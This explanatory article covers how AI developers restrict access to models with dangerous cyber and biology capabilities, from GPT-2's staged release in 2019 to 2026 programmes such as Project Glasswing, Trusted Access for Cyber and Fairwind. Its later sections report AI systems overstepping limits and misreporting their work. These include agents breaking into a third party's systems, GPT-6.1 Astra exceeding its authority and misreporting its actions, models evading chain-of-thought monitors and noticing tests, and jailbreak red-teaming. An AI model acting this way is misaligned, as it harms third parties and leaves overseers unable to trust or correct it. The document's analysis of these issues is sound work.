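# Restricted release and voluntary measures as responses to dangerous AI capabilities

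## What the remedies are and where they came from

A developer sometimes finds that one of its AI models has a hazardous capability, one that could cause severe harm if misused or badly directed. The developer can then keep the model inside the company, give access to a few selected users, widen access in steps, or build protections into the version it sells. It can also make public promises about its own conduct, and governments can require any of these measures by law. In most recent cases the capability has been finding and exploiting software flaws. This skill is dual-use because defenders can use it to find and repair flaws and attackers can use it to break in. Any limit on access that hampers attackers is therefore likely to hamper some defenders too.

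### The remedies and what each controls

Withholding means giving no one outside the company access to the model. It prevents all outside use unless someone steals the model, but it does not restrict use inside the company or stop a rival from building an equivalent.

Restricted release limits a model to users whom the developer or a government has approved. Some companies run this as a standing scheme, called a trusted access programme, which vets applicants and gives them capabilities that other customers cannot have. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and decides at each step whether to continue. Developers often combine the two by starting with a small group of approved users. But a developer can also restrict a model with no plan to widen access, or stage a release by publishing weaker versions to everyone first, as OpenAI did in 2019.

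Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit what users can get from a released model. They control use rather than access, and most of them work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot then monitor or withdraw that copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed the safety training from such models for a few hundred dollars or less.

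A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its conduct that no law enforces as such. A binding rule is a requirement that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders. Both apply to the company and affect the model only through it. Either could cover any of the measures above.

### What a remedy does and who decides

Arguments about these remedies often merge two questions: who gets the model and when, and who makes that decision and can hold the developer to it. A company, a group of companies and a state could all choose the same restricted release with the same list of users, but who made the choice would matter if the company later wanted to drop the restriction.

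Toh and Jain set out three arrangements for deciding who may use a powerful system. Developers can decide under their own published frameworks, which is fast but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain recommend the third arrangement, in which an independent body certifies each decision against published evidence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, had already proposed a similar body, a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who receives early access. It argued that auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

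Most restricted releases so far have been voluntary, in that no law required them. OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. Restricted release is therefore often a voluntary measure itself, rather than an alternative to one. Part of the dispute is about how far to rely on companies' promises as opposed to their actions, since outsiders can see that a company has withheld a model but must wait to see whether it will withhold the next one. Another part is about whether the company or someone else should set the limits. A critic can accept that a model should go to a few users first and still object to the company choosing them.

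Events in the United States in the summer of 2026 made it harder to distinguish voluntary limits from imposed ones. An executive order in June created a framework for federal agencies to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The framework gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that later that month OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. Anthropic had already taken two models offline to comply with a government directive. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was choosing which companies could use the newest models; a White House official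 denied that it issues approvals, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as de facto licensing under a framework that the government had still not published by October. Limits that a company adopts at officials' request, with no statute behind the request, fall somewhere between voluntary measures and binding rules.

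### How a risk comes to be acknowledged

These measures depend on somebody first judging the model dangerous. The developer usually starts with capability tests, giving the model tasks such as finding exploitable flaws in real software. It compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which its safety framework requires more protection. The safety framework is the developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which protections. The developer then publishes its findings in a report called a system card.

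Outside evaluators sometimes run their own tests before release, but they often have little time, limited access to the model and limited information about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) warns that these limits can make the tests less rigorous and reduce confidence in them. The company therefore holds most of the evidence. It also chooses the tests, sets the threshold for danger and writes the report, so outsiders have little to check its account against, whether it claims the model is dangerous or safe. Critics made the same complaint in 2019, before any company had a safety framework.

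### The GPT-2 case

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It therefore published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work. It claimed only that the delay would mean fewer organisations could publish such a model at first and would give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

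In May OpenAI settled on two mechanisms, staged release and sharing larger versions with selected partners. OpenAI released four versions on the schedule below. The last column shows how people in a Cornell University survey scored each version's news stories.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version public | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | no score reported |
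| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the case, lists Cornell as one of four partners. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles from the model's output. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that each copy could produce consistent propaganda. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after further training.

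Under OpenAI's terms, partners could not pass the model on, had to report every four weeks, and had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that language researchers reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's withholding of the model. They held that it was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate media hype. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, said that withholding the model inflated its reputation while preventing anyone from replicating it.

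Hugh Zhang made the fullest case for publication in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang agreed that society must restrict access to physically destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them, which is why photo-editing software had done little damage. Zhang also argued that withholding the model threatened the habit of sharing code on which the field had grown and left other researchers unable to verify results. Zhang would still have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate.

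Howard did not take a side on the restriction, but estimated that training an equivalent model would cost roughly $50,000 in rented computing, perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard thought a delay of a couple of months was worth having because it gave people time to prepare. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily find $100,000, while many of the small organisations that might build defences could not. This objection applies to any restriction that works by making a capability expensive.

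Other groups replicated GPT-2 about as fast as Howard expected. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had done so. None had yet published a full-size model, and some other laboratories had adopted staged releases, which OpenAI took as a sign that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, dropped his plan to publish a replica after talking with other researchers. Later in August two master's students at Brown University, with no previous experience of language modelling, published a replica made with about $50,000 worth of computing. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that because so many people could do the same, releasing the model was a reasonable first step towards countering its abuse. The field's informal restraint thus lasted about six months, until the two students ended it three months before OpenAI's own final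 release.

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues write that its staff had monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate. The staff found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no working code and no campaigns. They attributed the talk to press coverage in February, and it had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that such monitoring would probably miss a state or a sophisticated criminal group, and accepted that concealment was no longer a workable strategy, since motivated actors could replicate the model anyway.

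That finding doesn't support either side very strongly, because there would be no visible misuse if the delay had given people time to prepare, or if GPT-2 had never been dangerous. The case shows more clearly that a company could publish a model in steps, learn something between steps and finish on its own schedule. Even so, the partner studies only modestly influenced the outcome. OpenAI cited the small gain in credibility between the two largest versions as a reason to release the last one, but larger models from other groups were already public by then.

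*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) pointed out that both sides had also borrowed their reasoning from computer security. People who discover a software flaw normally warn the maker before publishing, because the maker can often write a repair within weeks and send it to every user. There is no comparable repair for convincing machine-written text. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI research than in computer security. Their caution applies less to models that are dangerous because they can find software flaws, since those flaws can usually be repaired.

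### From staged release to structured access

GPT-2 exposed a difficulty with controlling a model by publishing only some parts of it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that a file of trained parameters is both information and a tool, and that selective publication treats it only as information. As a result, users learn either too little to use the system at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies they considered sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but anyone determined enough could find a substitute online. A developer also cannot take back published information or stop recipients from passing it on.

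Shevlane's alternative is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let people use it through a controlled interface. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, through either the model's design or procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building a copy. GPT-2 does not meet this definition because its smaller versions were weaker at everything, including harmless tasks, and nothing stopped users from retraining them.

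OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, is Shevlane's early example. OpenAI approved users individually and sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it prohibited, such as spam, and those it judged case by case. It could monitor how customers used the model, cut off offenders and change the rules later. OpenAI also had commercial motives. Shevlane considers the objection that this arrangement concentrates power in the companies that run the interface, and replies that governments could set the terms of access instead, or an independent body could host models from many developers. Shevlane adds that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives them no say over how others use it.

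Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed these options on a single scale. Irene Solaiman was the first author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report and had since moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The scale has six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access, usually through a simple web page or chat window;
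- access through a programming interface, which lets outsiders build on the model and lets the developer track them;
- downloadable, where the developer publishes the model but keeps back some components, such as the training data;
- fully open, with every component public.

More open release makes outside research and auditing easier, but it also makes misuse harder to control. Large companies had become less open since GPT-2, and by 2022 they kept most of their powerful language models closed or limited.

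Solaiman treats gating, the selection of particular users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, interface or downloadable access. Gating is unreliable for downloads because recipients can share the files. Leaks can also cut short an early stage of release. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. The scale awkwardly makes staged release a level of its own, although it describes movement between levels. GPT-2, for example, moved from staged to downloadable.

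### Whether staging matters when progress is gradual

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the safety practices of AI companies, questioned whether companies should still be asked to stage their releases. The term had lost its precise meaning. In 2019 it meant publishing a weaker version of a model before the full one, but for models that users reached only through an interface, it meant little more than starting with a limited release and fixing whatever went wrong. Stein-Perlman argued that new releases rarely advanced the frontier by much, so there was little need to introduce them gradually. A company would also gain little from staging if it already tested its models well, left a margin for error, made them resistant to manipulation and monitored their use.

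Stein-Perlman qualified both points, writing that no company yet did all of those things very well and that staging would matter more once even a smallish advance could enable catastrophic misuse. Stein-Perlman tentatively asked developers to release a frontier model at first without the ability to retrain it and without powerful scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks), or to reserve those features for trusted users. One commenter replied that staging was also useful because it rules out publishing the weights on the first day.

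The size of the jumps has changed somewhat since then. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the jump to Claude Mythos Preview using the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gain to Mythos Preview was an estimated 44 or 54 points a year, depending on which earlier model is the baseline, or roughly 2.7 to 3.3 times the older pace. This is below the fivefold acceleration that the paper uses as its warning threshold. The scores are approximate, and a general index could miss a sharp rise in one dangerous skill.

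Stein-Perlman's own exception is the stronger reason to revisit the argument. In 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model could find software flaws, an ability that malicious hackers might use against critical networks. At that level of ability, even an ordinary-sized improvement may let people carry out serious attacks they could not have managed before. Testing before release is also still not dependable enough to replace staged release. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which can hide a dangerous ability until after release, and outside evaluators still work under the limits that Charnock and colleagues describe.

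## What developers did with models they judged dangerous in 2026

AI developers restricted models in 2026 because of two hazards. One was misuse, in which a person gets a model's help with an attack. The other was the model's own behaviour. Without anyone asking for harm, a model may go beyond what its user authorised or give a false account of what it did.

Vetting users reduces misuse because it keeps the model away from people likely to attack others. It does little about the model's own behaviour, since a well-meaning hospital security team would be running the same model as everyone else. To address that hazard, a developer has to retrain the model, monitor it and stop it when necessary, or withhold it. Most of the year's restrictions were responses to misuse, but in September OpenAI released one model that raised both hazards and dropped another because of how it behaved.

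### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The danger, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected this ability to spread before long, possibly to developers who would not handle it carefully, and warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

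As evidence, Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. They included some in every major operating system and web browser, and the model had found nearly all of them without human steering. Anthropic described three cases that the makers had already repaired:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, which let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it;
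- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem;
- several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, which the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details. The code does not reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can confirm that it already had them in April. Outsiders could therefore check some of the claims later, but not the total number of flaws or how serious the typical one was. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was its first for a model it was not offering commercially.

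Anthropic gave access to the model through a partnership called Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself; the chipmakers Broadcom and NVIDIA; the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

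Partners could use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own software and open-source code for flaws or staging controlled break-ins to test their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share as much as they could of what they learned, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

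Anthropic set no end date for the restriction. It hoped to eventually give all its users access to models of this class, but only after it had built safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards first on a less risky Opus model.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the partnership to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others relied on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

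Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing's 200 or so members were at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic said it had not opened the model to everyone because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built robust enough safeguards.

### The split into Fable 5 and Mythos 5

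One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. It offered the model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had new safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders, had some of those safeguards removed.

Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that examine requests and block the model from answering certain ones. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier detects such a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

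Anthropic gave new evidence of danger in cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that a Mythos model needed only 31 minutes in a recent test to write a working attack on a known flaw in the Windows kernel. Attacks written that quickly threaten anyone who does not install a fix at once. Anthropic also asked models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic noted that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is an early warning and falls well short of showing that the model could design such a virus.

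The evidence for the safeguards was mostly favourable. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, although nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers. Anthropic then paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief initial session. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. To help detect them, it began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days.

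On 2 June, Anthropic described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, but the Fable 5 safeguards gave up much of the precision. Anthropic said on 9 June that they would block some harmless requests, and for the time being it diverted most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. This let it release the model sooner than if it had waited for safeguards that could tell a vaccine researcher from someone making a weapon, but it also limited what legitimate researchers could do with the model.

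Existing users of Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5 immediately, at $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic planned a separate programme for a small number of biology researchers, in which it would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Anthropic said it would widen access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government, but Axios reported no clear timeline.

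These restrictions were aimed at misuse. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5 showed a low level of deception and other misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developer does not intend), about the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic took both new models offline from 12 June to 1 July because of a US export-control order, as described in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

On 6 October, Anthropic launched an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, a standing scheme for cyber defenders. Qualifying security professionals can apply for three levels of access, all of which include Anthropic's most capable models, among them the newer Mythos 5.1, with fewer requests blocked. Six months after Glasswing began, its members, whom Anthropic had selected, moved into a level called Specialized Access.

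### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI kept selling its main models to everyone and relaxed the safeguards for users who could show that they were cyber defenders. It had started this scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that protect critical software. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests.

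The hazard was again misuse. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 as having "high" cyber capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It considered its safeguards good enough to release the ordinary version broadly, but wanted tighter controls on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused fewer requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) contains no test results for GPT-5.4-Cyber, so the public case for restricting it was based on the rating and on what OpenAI had trained the model to do. Its new abilities included analysing compiled software for flaws without the source code.

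At first only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI warned that it might limit their use of arrangements under which it keeps no customer data, because under those arrangements it can see little of what users are doing. OpenAI also gave the model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to test its abilities and safeguards.

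By 7 May OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 and defined three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. A user asks for a program that exploits the flaw, to check whether a repair works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and may instead offer a harmless scanner that checks the software's version. The same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server for a user approved for trusted access, but refuses to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds that attack, since it is for security staff who have permission to try to break into the systems they are testing.

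OpenAI expected GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable. It limited the preview to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure and required stronger verification and account controls. From 1 June, individuals using its most permissive models had to turn on phishing-resistant login, while organisations could instead confirm that they already used it. Users approved for trusted access to GPT-5.5 still could not get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems. OpenAI expected to widen access as it became better at verifying users, confining them to approved uses and detecting misuse.

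OpenAI restricted access much less than Glasswing did. A small business without approval could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards on the day of release, whereas nobody outside Anthropic's chosen group could use Mythos Preview at all. OpenAI's restrictions were lighter partly because it did not rate GPT-5.4 at its highest level of danger. OpenAI also restricted a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted users.

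A capability rating did not always determine who could use a model. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6's cyber capability High, the same as GPT-5.4's, but in June it limited access to the whole model at the government's request.

### Google's Fairwind Program and Gemini 4 Argon

Google launched its own restricted scheme, the Fairwind Program, on 2 September. It began with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model specialised for security, which members use with CodeMender, a tool for finding and repairing flaws. Four Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) that early access would give defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers could exploit new capabilities.

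Google gave priority to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and companies whose software many others depend on. It listed more than 650 partners, over three times as many as Glasswing had in June. Members had to restrict use to their own security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams and adopt protections such as multi-factor authentication. Other Google Cloud customers could still use CodeMender with publicly available models.

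Flynn gave much less evidence of danger than Anthropic had given in April. The announcement mostly describes the product's advantages, such as producing tested repairs in minutes instead of weeks at a fraction of the cost of larger models. It includes no test results showing what an attacker could do with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. An outsider would struggle to tell from it whether the model needed restricting or whether Google was mainly introducing a security service to important customers.

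Around the end of September, Google unveiled a more powerful general model, Gemini 4 Argon, and gave it first to trusted cyber defenders. Google said paid API users and AI Ultra subscribers would get it next but confirmed no date for a general launch, according to Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Google also gave a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to Fairwind members first.

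Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google was opening Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. Consumers still needed a paid plan at that point. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* that Google was bringing Argon to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, through the Gemini app and Google Search, two weeks after unveiling it. Defenders had Argon for about two weeks before the public, whereas Anthropic's partners had used a Mythos-class model for at least two months before Fable 5 appeared.

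Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses misuse separately from loss of control, its term for the danger that people can no longer direct or stop a model. Google lists Fairwind as a form of trusted access and treats monitoring and preventing harmful model actions as a separate protection. Fairwind was therefore only one of Google's safety measures for Argon, and the public release relied on the others.

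### GPT-6 Astra and the two routes to harm

On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks that use them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

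OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives more detailed evidence than OpenAI gave for restricting GPT-5.4-Cyber. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which models build attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, while writing far less text. It also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) during the test. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file, and found a way to give an ordinary account full control of a well-protected operating system.

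OpenAI then identified two ways this ability could cause harm. Malicious people could use Astra to attack others, or Astra could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's agents had already taken such an action earlier in the summer, when they broke into a third party's systems during a hacking test. Astra was not involved in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, but the company paused some frontier training for two weeks afterwards.

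To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more often. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used additional classifiers to catch what the model missed and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky.

OpenAI built a test for unauthorised actions, based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting but forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added a system that checks the model's reasoning and actions during customer use and can automatically stop a task.

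Two other findings make the zero less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control than its predecessor over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6 Astra as highly aware of when it was being tested, so it may have behaved better in this test than it would in ordinary use.

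OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. A limited group of organisations received it first, and subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI restricted the advanced cyber functions for longer. A small group of testers could use them at launch, and OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. The arrangement resembled Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but OpenAI also monitored for unauthorised behaviour in every external use of Astra that involved tools.

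### The decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after that release, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had overstepped its authority and misreported its actions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI did not offer the model to vetted users either. That choice makes sense because even an approved defender who gives such a model access to important systems has to worry about what it will do there and whether it will report its work truthfully.

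Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and through its API (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Like its predecessor, it met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the company's category for models that can help build better ones.

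Before this release, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refused, after finding that jailbreaks had become more effective. It also strengthened its protections against distillation, monitored the model more closely and tightened security inside the company, partly to guard against unauthorised actions by its models.

SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests models for biological risks, prompted another change. It received early access on 26 October, including to a version without biological safeguards. When OpenAI had switched off the separate biological classifiers, SecureBio found that the model itself rarely refused requests on evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this four days later, and OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2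 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), so the correction restored a second layer of protection. It also shows that outside testers can get a model changed before release, even with only about three weeks.

There is less evidence that OpenAI fixed the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. In the main findings of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as Mowshowitz sets them out, OpenAI compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the dropped model, and that comparison does not show how much worse the dropped model was. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than whatever GPT-6.1 Astra misreported,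 but it is a fault of the same general kind, and OpenAI evidently judged it acceptable.

The table separates the two hazards for each case.

| Model and date in 2026 | Misuse by people | Model's own behaviour | Who got access first | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Not the reason for the limit | Eleven outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations | About 150 more on 2 June; upgrade to Mythos 5 on 9 June |
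| GPT-5.4-Cyber, 14 April | Fewer refusals of security requests | Not the reason for the limit | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | Hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation | Low level of misalignment in Anthropic's tests | The public, with Opus 4.8 answering risky requests | Offline 12 June to 1 July, then public again |
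| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | Same model with cyber safeguards lifted | Same result as Fable 5 | Glasswing members | Offline 12 June to 1 July; open to applications through a three-level programme from 6 October |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, 2 September | Attackers exploiting new cyber capabilities | Not the reason for the limit | Governments and other Fairwind partners, over 650 in all | Google planned to admit more partners |
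| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Critical level of cyber capability | Risk of unauthorised attacks | Selected organisations; a few testers for advanced cyber work | ChatGPT subscribers within days; Daybreak Blue planned for more defenders |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Not the reason for the decision | Overstepped its authority and misreported its actions | Nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI dropped it and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
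| Gemini 4 Argon, about the end of September | Cyber and other misuse, assessed separately | Loss of control, assessed separately | Trusted cyber defenders | Developers, businesses and paying consumers from 13 October |

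## The case for giving defenders access first

Anthropic and Google gave much the same reason for giving defenders access to their cyber models before other customers. Other developers will eventually build models that are just as good at finding flaws, so attackers will get the capability whatever any one company does. Defenders need longer than attackers to act on a flaw, because they have to test a fix and install it on every affected machine. Early access lets defenders fix flaws before attackers find them, so the capability does less harm when it spreads.

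In June Anthropic said it expected the spread it had predicted in April to give many other AI companies comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, a page introducing the programme, describes early access as "a head start" for the defenders of essential systems.

Google used the same phrase in July, when *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) announced a limited pilot for governments and trusted partners. It reported that within two hours the model had found flaws in Google's public interfaces that would let an outsider run programs on Google's machines, and that the model had also written an exploit that worked every time and got past standard protections. The order of access matters here because Google's staff could fix the flaws, while an attacker with the same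 model could have used them to break in. In September, when a successor model went to Fairwind members, Flynn called early access a "vital adaptation window".

### Why fixing a flaw takes longer than using it

An attacker who finds a flaw needs only a program that exploits it. A software maker has to build a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it, and then every customer has to test and install it. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024 to show why makers test so carefully. Hospitals and utilities have the hardest time because installing a fix can interrupt systems that run all day.

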